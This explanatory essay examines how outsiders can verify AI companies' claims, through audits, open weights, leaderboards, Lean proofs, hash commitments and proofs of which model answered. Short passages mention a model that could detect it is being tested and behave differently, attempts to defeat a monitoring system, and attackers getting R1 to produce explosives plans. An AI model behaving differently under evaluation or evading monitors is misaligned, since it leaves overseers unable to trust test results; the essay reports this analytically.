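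Readers have less reason to discount METR's statement that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration, or its disclosure that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence. Anthropic had little to gain from either, or from METR's complaints in May, so these criticisms are good evidence that METR doesn't simply write what Anthropic would like. A sceptic could reply that although METR criticized Anthropic's reasoning in both May and November, it agreed each time that the models posed little risk of catastrophe. A case in which METR thought Anthropic ought to stop would be a better test of METR's independence.

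Gyges's remaining objection is that METR can't compel Anthropic to do anything. As a small example, METR could report that Anthropic had dropped the check on computing power, but a bank supervisor could have insisted on seeing the figures.

### Could lawmakers see what METR saw?

The journalist Kelsey Piper, who had earlier exposed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz endorsed the idea. He would have preferred fewer redactions but was willing to accept them to get the report at all. He wanted Congress to see the full version and whatever else Anthropic and its chief executive know.

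A congressional committee can use a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence, to compel an unwilling company to hand over material, and can examine it in a closed session. This would give outsiders the power to demand evidence, which METR lacks, without requiring Anthropic to show its methods to rivals. The main risk is a leak, since members of Congress and their staff are less used to handling trade secrets than METR is, and some may have political reasons to reveal them.

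On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, requested the unredacted report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In the company's letter to Byrne, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) explained that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White, who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, said the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She also accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess. She didn't say whether or when it would release the material.

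Byrne (2026) replied the same day, also under the title *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He recognized the case for not publishing commercial secrets, but said Anthropic could still show them to his committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

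Byrne had the better argument. Anthropic had already let METR see the evidence in confidence, so its reason for secrecy doesn't rule out showing it to some outsiders. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, but it could address that by letting a few committee members read the report in a locked room without taking copies. A British committee can formally demand documents, but it has little power to punish a refusal, particularly by an American company.

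Lawmakers might not learn much from the report on their own. METR's specialists spent eleven weeks on the evidence and still found much of it ambiguous, so a politician who spent an afternoon with it would probably rely on METR's interpretation. A committee would learn more from the unredacted report if it could also ask scientists with no ties to METR or Anthropic whether they would have drawn the same conclusions.

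### What readers still take on trust

METR told readers several things they could not have established themselves. Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, appeared to be improving about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power was not the reason. Anthropic had also been less sure in private than in public that the speed-up was below a factor of two. METR gave a wide range of uncertainty for its main estimate, which is more useful to readers than a confident claim from either side of the AI debate.

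To accept all this, a reader has to trust that Anthropic kept accurate records and withheld nothing that would have changed METR's mind, and that METR weighed the ambiguous evidence sensibly. METR's criticisms of Anthropic are a reason to believe that METR reports honestly what it sees, but a much weaker reason to believe that its guess of 80% is any good. The guess would be easier to judge if a second group had the same access and reached its own estimate before seeing METR's.

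## Does openness show that a company is honest or right?

A company's refusal to share is often weak evidence against it, but sharing might still be good evidence in its favour. That depends on whether sharing is harder for companies that are dishonest or wrong. The economist Michael Spence explained the logic in 1973 using education as an example. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but if studying is harder for less able people, employers can use a degree to identify the able ones, even if the course taught them nothing useful. If studying were equally hard for everybody, employers would learn nothing about ability from the degree.

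Disclosure can separate companies with sound evidence from those with poor evidence under a similar condition:

$$\text{cost of disclosing if sound} < \text{gain from being believed} < \text{cost of disclosing if unsound}$$

In an invented example, being believed is worth $10 million to a company. Publishing its evidence costs any company $2 million, because rivals learn from it, and a company with poor evidence loses another $20 million if somebody exposes the problem. If the chance of exposure is 80%, publishing would cost the company with poor evidence $18 million on average, so it doesn't publish, and readers can trust the companies that do. If the chance is only 20%, the average cost falls to $6 million, and the company with poor evidence publishes too. The companies then pool again, this time by all publishing.

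Openness is therefore a credible signal only when someone competent is likely to check what the company discloses. Even then, it shows only that the company is confident. If a developer's training data accidentally included the answers to a test, the developer would believe its model's high score and see no risk in publishing it. Publishing can be good evidence that a company is honest, but outsiders usually have to examine what it published to find out whether it is right.

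### What "open" can mean

Companies call themselves open for releasing quite different things, and each lets outsiders check something different.

| What the company releases | What an outsider can check | What the outsider still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How the model does on any test, and what happens inside it | How the company trained it |
| Training data | Whether the data include test questions, pirated books or private details | That this is all of the data |
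| Training code | Whether the method matches its description | That the company ran this code on the data it describes |
| Test results | Whether the grading was fair, if the individual answers are included | That there were no worse results |
| Incident reports | Whether outside victims tell the same story | That the company left no incidents out |

Test results alone are the easiest disclosure to fake, since a company that publishes a score and keeps the model private is unlikely to be contradicted. If the company also releases the weights, a false score is much more likely to be exposed, because thousands of people can run the same test that week. With the data and code as well, outsiders could in principle retrain the model and compare the two. This is the closest thing AI has to repeating an experiment, though hardly anyone could afford to do it for a leading model.

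Releasing weights is also hard to undo and can be dangerous. DeepSeek's own researchers warn that further training could weaken a public model's safety protections. A developer that keeps its weights closed for this reason may be behaving more responsibly than one that releases them, so people who trust companies simply for being open would sometimes trust the wrong one.

### Why companies give models away

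Companies have sensible business reasons to release their models openly, but these reasons would appeal just as much to a company whose safety tests were misleading. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business. He said that giving its Llama models away would keep Meta from depending on a competitor's system, and that outside programmers would build tools Meta could use. Nvidia, which sells chips, also releases open models, and people who run them tend to need chips. A little-known start-up can win users with a free download, and a Chinese start-up can reach foreign companies that would never send their data to a server in China.

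The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. In 2024, the language researchers Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse warned that this exemption gave companies a motive for "open-washing", or claiming credit for openness while withholding most of what outsiders need. They scored more than 40 text and image generators on 14 aspects of openness and found that, for many systems described as open source, the developers had released little more than the weights. Developers were especially reluctant to disclose training data.

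The same year, David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker went further, arguing in *Nature* that even a fully open model leaves most people dependent on the few companies with enough computing power to build or run one at scale. They also argued that companies have used the language of openness to influence regulation. These are good reasons to doubt that openness spreads power, but they are a weaker objection to openness as a source of evidence, because a university with a modest budget can learn a lot from a model it could never have built.

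The problem with training data has persisted. The standard definition of open-source AI, adopted in October 2024, asks for a description of the training data rather than the data themselves, but the releases Mozilla examined lacked even that. A few developers disclose much more. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the data and code for its OLMo models, and in 2025 it released a tool that matches a model's answers to passages in the training data. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre took a similar approach with their Apertus model. Neither group depends on selling its models, so they had less to lose by being open than a company would.

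### An open model with a misleading score

In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, which Willison reproduces, praised the model's performance relative to its cost and cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score ranked second, behind a Google model, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But Meta got that score with an "experimental chat version" it had not released, and people who tried the public model soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard version.

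LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customized to please human voters. According to the newsletter AiNews, the public version did worse in LMArena's tests than several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

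In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had labelled its entry experimental. Meta also said it tries out many versions of its models. The announcement was therefore accurate if read closely, but it used one model's score to advertise another, and most readers could not have known how much the two differed.

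Llama 4's open weights made the problem easy to expose, because anyone could compare the public model with the leaderboard's version, but they didn't prevent the misleading comparison. Outsiders also couldn't use the weights to check a separate rumour, which Meta denied, that it had trained Llama 4 on the questions from standard tests. They would have needed the training data for that.

Meta had also been testing other versions in private. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 of Meta's private variants on the leaderboard in a single month before the launch. LMArena let a few favoured companies do this and publish only the scores they liked. Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality even without tampering. If 27 variants were equally good and chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of about 10 points, the best score would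 be about 20 points too high on average.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, and they say so in the paper. They began investigating after noticing that one of their own models appeared in fewer comparisons than its rivals. Their stake in the rankings is a reason to check their work carefully, and much of it can be checked because they drew largely on public records of the votes. They recommend that LMArena permanently publish the score of every version a company submits, including private ones. That would supply the missing results, so a company's general reputation for openness would no longer matter much.

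### What DeepSeek's reviewers obtained

DeepSeek had already released R1's weights and described its method before submitting the model to *Nature*. The main idea was to reward the model for correctly solving problems with checkable answers, without showing it worked examples written by people. In response to the reviewers, the company clarified what kinds of data it had used, added details about safety and toned down language that made the model sound human, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It also disclosed for the first time that training R1 had cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model.

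The reviewers didn't get the training data published. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) offer samples, statistics and an account of how they made the data. An updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a collection that includes 26,000 mathematics questions and 17,000 programming problems, and explains that the team left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to grade automatically. Another research group could build a similar collection from this description, but couldn't check whether the original contained test questions. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* objects that the opaque data make the study hard to reproduce.

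The missing data mattered most for assessing an accusation from OpenAI, whose researchers reportedly believed that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. It was more qualified about the base model in the preprint, where it acknowledged that the web pages it collected included many answers written by OpenAI's models. It said it did not intentionally add such material during the last phase of the base model's training, but did not mention the earlier phases.

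Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek had not used OpenAI's examples. He was largely persuaded that it hadn't, because other laboratories had tried the method and got good results without them. Those results show only that DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's examples, so it could still have used them. But they are much better evidence than the company's denial, and other laboratories could produce them because DeepSeek had published enough for them to try the method.

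Another reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, said DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", but he thought the company's account of how R1 reasons went beyond the evidence. As he explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the training rewarded every part of an answer that ended correctly, including detours and dead ends, so the text that looks like reasoning may not reveal how the model solved the problem.

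By Spence's logic, publishing the recipe was a fairly strong signal, because laboratories around the world would have found out within weeks if it didn't work. Peer review was less risky, since R1 had been public for months by then. Guo and colleagues also reported that R1's built-in safety was only moderate, about the same as that of a version of GPT-4o from the previous year, and that attackers could get it to produce plans for making explosives. A company has little to gain by inventing results like these, although admitting some weaknesses doesn't show that it looked hard for others.

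### OpenAI publishes its curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released figures that most of its competitors would have kept private. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, a measure of how badly each one predicted unseen text after its first stage of training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. He wants companies to agree on limits based on metrics like pretraining loss.

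Text reaches a model in small pieces called tokens. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and there are $N$ tokens in the test, then

$$\text{loss} = \text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options.

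METR used the figures within two days. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity had fallen by about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it. Anyone with a spreadsheet can repeat this calculation, but only METR and Anthropic can examine most of the evidence behind METR's earlier finding about Anthropic.

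Other people soon disagreed about what the figures meant. *gw's Shortform* (2026), an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and that the sudden improvement could be that delayed work arriving all at once, which would explain the bend without any acceleration in the underlying research. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape might come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the test set was small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the period, which could affect the comparison.

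OpenAI tested its models on its own private code, so outsiders could argue about the interpretation but couldn't repeat the test. A rival's loss on different text would not be comparable. The measure also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

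The disclosure does seem to have disadvantages for OpenAI, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called it "great and rare transparency". But it also benefited the company. Investors can see from the curve that OpenAI's models are improving faster than ever, and the curve supports a way of setting limits that OpenAI proposed. A company with a flat curve would have had less reason to publish. None of this suggests that the numbers are wrong, but publishing them does not prove that OpenAI is equally candid about its safety tests.

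Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later, after Mowshowitz publicly called on it to. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that companies rarely share such data and that he was "responding in kind". This is a little like the unravelling that economists predict, but it's too early to say whether the remaining companies will follow.

### Philosophers against transparency

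Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC that transparency reduces secrecy, but that trust is damaged mainly by deception. An organization can publish many documents and still mislead people. Transparency may even make it less honest, because people write evasively when they know that strangers will read everything they write. She thinks people can place trust well only if they can assess what they are told and question whoever told them. A 2012 Royal Society report on open science, to which she contributed, accordingly called for data to be intelligible and assessable as well as accessible.

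Meta's "experimental" label is a good example of what worries her. The label was public, but most people who read the score had no way of knowing what it implied. DeepSeek's exchange with its reviewers comes closer to what she recommends, because people who understood the work could ask questions and the company had to answer them.

Stephen John, a philosopher at Cambridge, objects to openness as a general rule for communicating science. In a 2018 paper, he argues that many people have a false picture of how science works, in which honest researchers never disagree or make awkward judgment calls. If scientists reveal what they actually do, these people may stop trusting work that deserves trust. His main example is the hacked e-mails from the Climatic Research Unit, where ordinary scientific behaviour looked like a conspiracy to readers with this false picture.

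His argument is strongest when there are independent reasons to think the scientists are reliable, as there were in climate science. The public is still trying to find out whether AI companies are reliable, so it would be odd to let them hide their disagreements on the grounds that people might misunderstand. His point still has some merit, because a company that publishes its researchers' doubts about a safety test may look worse than one that confidently reports a single number. A reader who punishes the first company gives both a reason to be less open.

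In *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen objects to the effect transparency has on experts. Their best reasons often make sense only to people with similar training. If they have to justify themselves to everyone else, they can invent reasons that sound acceptable or limit themselves to decisions outsiders will understand. The second option is more honest, but it makes their work worse. Nguyen still thinks experts should face scrutiny, because transparency also exposes bias and corruption. He sees a real trade-off, and thinks people who demand transparency tend to notice only one side of it.

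The same thing could happen to AI developers once a published number becomes a target. Lorica reports that Anthropic, in its response to OpenAI, pointed out that a limit on pretraining loss would encourage companies to get more of their progress from later training, which brings its own alignment problems. An expert evaluator might similarly set aside a hunch about a model's strange behaviour and rely on a benchmark score she can defend in public. Letting other experts see her reasoning in confidence would reduce this pressure, but the public would have to trust those experts too.

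### Does openness make people more trusting?

In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 57% of Americans said they trusted research findings more when the data were openly available, and 58% said they trusted research less when an industry had funded it. But people may react differently to an actual study than they say they would in a survey.

In work published in 2022, Tom Rosman and colleagues tested whether open research practices and the source of funding affect trust in research in Germany. In a survey of 504 people, sharing materials, data and code was associated with higher trust. In an experiment with 588 people, they varied whether researchers used open practices and whether the funding was public or private. Openness raised trust in the experiment too, but less consistently. They had predicted that openness would make up for some of the distrust that private funding causes, but found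 no evidence that it did. Of these results, this one matters most for AI companies, whose research is almost all privately funded.

Admitting to problems can reduce trust. In 2018, Farid Anvari and Daniël Lakens told some of their 1,129 participants that many psychology studies had failed when other researchers repeated them. This lowered trust in past research. Only the group that also heard about reforms meant to fix the problem, including greater openness, trusted future research less as well. Tobias Wingen and colleagues later found that telling people psychology had become more transparent did not significantly restore their trust.

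Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues got a more encouraging result in a study of more than 13,000 Danes and Americans during the Covid-19 pandemic. Being frank about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to take the vaccine. A company that reports a disappointing safety test might likewise lose some customers and gain credibility, although health authorities probably started with more goodwill.

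Higher trust isn't much use if people trust the wrong sources. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, participants estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid more when participants guessed higher suggested $20 when this incentive was secret and $24 when it was disclosed, perhaps because they felt the warning entitled them to exaggerate. Participants discounted the advice, but not by enough. They guessed about $17 when the incentive was secret and $18 when it was disclosed, compared with $14 when the adviser was paid for accuracy.

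A similar doubt applies to open data, since Nuijten and colleagues found no sign that it was associated with fewer errors. A reader would do better to ask whether anyone has used the data. Other laboratories had tried DeepSeek's recipe, and LMArena had tested the public version of Llama 4. A layperson could learn either fact from a news story.

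## Which claims can be checked without the evidence being handed over?

Outsiders can check some of a company's claims even if it shares almost nothing. This works best when the company can show a finished result, such as a mathematical proof, that is right or wrong no matter who produced it. It works much less well for claims about how a model will behave or what goes on inside the company.

### Proofs that a computer can check

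On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, whose weights are closed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Mathematicians can accept a proof written in Lean from a company they don't trust, because a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. In an ordinary paper, a mathematician can write "clearly" and leave the reader to fill the gap, but Lean requires every step. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, someone has to write the numbers as 2a and 2b, show that 2a + 2b equals 2(a + b), and justify each step by a rule. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator,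 Leonardo de Moura, suggests that mathematicians most love being able to work with people they have never met, which this checking also makes possible.

*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, describes a few ways a Lean file can still mislead people. Whoever writes the file could assume the conclusion as an extra axiom or prove a different statement from the one in the title. They could also leave in the command "sorry", which lets through an unproved step and everything built on it.

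Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about such proofs. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) explains how Lean's users applied them. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit his proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled his code and got the same proof file. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, provided standard set theory is sound.

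*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but this is not a worry because many other people had checked the proof.

A reader can therefore accept the theorem without trusting Anthropic. The checks don't show how much of the proof Claude found by itself, how many attempts failed or how much computing power it used. Experts could not easily judge this from the proof either, because nobody had yet understood it two days after its release, as KIberblick noted.

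For people trying to judge how capable AI is, these details can matter more than the theorem. Anthropic has also produced a Lean version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a job that mathematicians had expected to take years. According to the company's account, reported by SiliconANGLE, an internal model finished in 11 days with limited high-level help from humans and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anyone who has the Lean files can count and check the theorems, but has to take Anthropic's word for the 11 days and the limited help. Anthropic also admitted that its first attempt had failed, which a proof checker could not have detected.

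Outsiders can test some attacks on cryptography by trying them. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, the model it had restricted because of its hacking ability, had found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimated work needed to recover a secret key from the smallest version fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. An outsider can generate a key that Anthropic has never seen and try the attack on it. Attacking the larger versions would still take an estimated 2<sup>108</sup> or more, far too much work for anyone to carry out, so outsiders have to examine the reasoning behind that estimate.

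### Commitments

A company that can't yet publish a document can use a hash function to prove later that it hasn't changed the document. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, turns "hello" into a string beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Hashing a text takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same SHA-256 string.

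Suppose a company finishes a safety report in March but can't release it until June. In March it publishes the report's hash as a commitment. When the report comes out in June, readers hash it themselves and compare the two hashes. If the company has changed even a comma, they won't match.

Short secrets need extra protection. If the whole document is the word "pass" or "fail", a reader can hash both words in March and see which one matches. The company therefore adds a long random value before hashing:

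$$\text{commitment} = \text{hash}(\text{random value} + \text{document})$$

A reader who doesn't know the random value would have to guess both it and the word, and there are far too many combinations to try. In June the company reveals both. The random value is less necessary for long documents, because it is hard to guess a whole report word for word.

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard listed 7,349 commitments, each a hash of the details of one software flaw that Mythos Preview or another Claude model had found. The public sees only the hash and a date until Anthropic tells the software's maintainers about the flaw. A severity rating then appears, and the name of the software and the type of flaw appear after the deadline for secrecy passes. The dashboard also listed public vulnerability records for at least 90 of the flaws (a little over 1%), in programs such as LibreOffice and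 Wireshark, so Anthropic had revealed the software and the type of flaw in those cases.

When the full details match a commitment, readers know that Anthropic didn't embellish them after making it. They still have to examine the software to find out whether the flaw is real. The dates are weaker evidence, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. Showing that Anthropic had a report by 1 June requires a copy of the ledger that someone else saved by then.

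A company can also abuse commitments by committing to "pass" and "fail" separately, then revealing whichever suits it. Anthropic's ledger makes this harder because withdrawn entries remain visible. But the ledger includes only flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. By 2 November, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them.

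### Proving which model answered

Someone who sends a question to a closed model can't tell which model answered it. The company could substitute a cheaper one, or give the public a different version from the one it gave evaluators. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that partly solves this problem. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

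A standard illustration involves a colour-blind man with a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. His friend says they are different colours. The man puts them behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If his friend couldn't tell the balls apart, she would have about a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row. Twenty correct answers therefore convince him that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

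FlashProve applies the same principle to the arithmetic inside a model:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights. Preparing it takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.
2. The provider answers a request in the normal way.
3. It then generates a proof that the committed weights produced that answer. A hash function takes the place of the man's random choices, so nobody has to question the provider in person.
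4. The user's computer checks the proof in about 17 seconds, without seeing the weights.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that generating a proof takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model, and that the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is nearly 19 megabytes. FlashProve can't handle longer requests, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), and 1,024 tokens is perhaps 750 words of English. FlashProve is still much faster than the only earlier proof for the same model, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve takes about nine seconds for that many when it handles requests in batches.

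A provider could be asked to prove only one in 1,000 of its answers, chosen at random after it had replied. This would add less than 10% to its computing. If it substituted another model in 1% of its answers, 300 of these checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's open models, and calls the work "intermediate progress". Its researchers used Lean to prove the protocol's main security properties but, as Pogorelec notes, they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so someone still has to check that by hand.

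If the system were ready for everyday use, METR could test a model under one commitment, and customers could then confirm that they were getting the same weights. Customers would not learn whether METR's tests were any good, how the company had trained the model, or whether its staff were using a more dangerous model.

### Questions the company hasn't seen

If outsiders write new test questions and keep them from the developer, they don't need to inspect the model's training data to make sure it hasn't memorized the test. Readers then have to trust that the questions were new and that the developer hadn't seen them.

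Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. It kept nearly all the problems private, and the best models at the time solved fewer than 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Few people noticed until January 2025, when a post on LessWrong pointed out that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about its involvement.

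Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this promise. But a developer with access to the questions can get a misleadingly high score without training on them, for instance by trying several versions of a model and announcing the one that does best. In December, readers had no way of knowing they needed to consider this possibility.

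Epoch responded by preparing a set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it on FrontierMath, and it scored about 10%. That score wasn't proof of cheating either, because the released model differed from the December one, OpenAI had probably used more computing power in its own test, and the set of problems had changed.

A set of 50 questions can reveal only large discrepancies. A model with a true success rate of 25% could easily score anywhere from 13% to 37% by chance. Testing a closed model also usually means sending the questions to the company's computers, so after the first test outsiders have to either write new questions or trust the company not to keep the old ones.

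### Asking a panel of experts

Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but it can't determine whether a bank should replace its software because of it. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic sent several cryptographers a collection of results about lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions and is meant to withstand quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found the results. The most striking result was a new quantum attack on some of the problems behind two American encryption standards.

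Two weeks later, the cryptographers, writing as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They concluded that the attack does not currently threaten the standards. Even against the smallest versions, it would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks. The attack has an advantage only as a quantity called the degree grows, but the standards fix the degree at 256 and increase security in another way. The group expected someone to improve the attack soon, but recommended continuing the move to the new standards because a quantum computer could break the older systems much more easily.

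Anthropic had given members of the group early access, but it also published the papers, so any cryptographer who disagrees can say why. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, also concluded that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography.

The group had less evidence for checking what Anthropic had not found. Anthropic said it had found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice system with an ordinary computer. This is reassuring only if Anthropic searched thoroughly, and the group's assessment includes no measure of that. CIRG therefore urged AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each.

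Five days later, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government but would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries, which leaves the public much less to check. They have a good reason for secrecy, since attackers could use the details. The companies could still publish cryptographic commitments to their findings now and open them once people have switched to safer systems. If the attacks need little enough computing power, an outsider could also create a key and ask the companies to break it. But the companies say the public faces no immediate threat, so the attacks may need too much computing power to demonstrate, and a demonstration would tell attackers which system to study.

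### Three sorts of claim

All these methods test what a company presents, but they don't show whether it left out unfavourable evidence. A company could prove that its model gave 1,000 harmless answers without mentioning that the next one was dangerous. How much this matters depends on the claim.

| Claim | What would support it | How much hidden evidence matters |
|---|---|---|
| "Our model can do this" | A success on a task that outsiders chose | Little, unless the claim is about reliability or cost |
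| "Our model will not do that" | Good behaviour in every relevant situation | A great deal, since one hidden failure could refute it |
| "AI is speeding up our research" | Internal records, and a comparison with research done without AI | A great deal, since the company chooses what to measure and report |

Readers can check a claim that a model proved a theorem by reading the proof, even if the developer doesn't disclose how many attempts failed. Those failures matter to someone who wants to know whether the model can prove the next theorem and how much it would cost. A dangerous ability is harder to demonstrate, because nobody should ask a model to help build a working biological weapon just to test a claim.

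**"Our model will not do that."** Even if a model doesn't fail in 30,000 randomly chosen conversations, its failure rate could still be just under one in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, that could mean nearly 10,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, which they won't if users try to provoke the model or the model can detect that it is being tested.

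Companies can also describe their tests too broadly. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected a passage to make clear that it had tried to defeat only one key component of its monitoring system. A commitment to the test results would not have exposed this mistake, because the results could be genuine even if the description was wrong.

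Outsiders can't check a company's claim that **"AI is speeding up our research"** by querying a model, because the claim depends on how fast the company would have worked without AI. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's records, could only estimate how much of Anthropic's faster progress was due to AI. A company could make the claim easier to check by committing to its productivity records every month, so that it couldn't revise them later. It could also choose tasks at random for its staff to do without AI, and let an outsider compare the results. But the company would still decide which tasks went into the experiment, and could leave out the ones where AI helps least.
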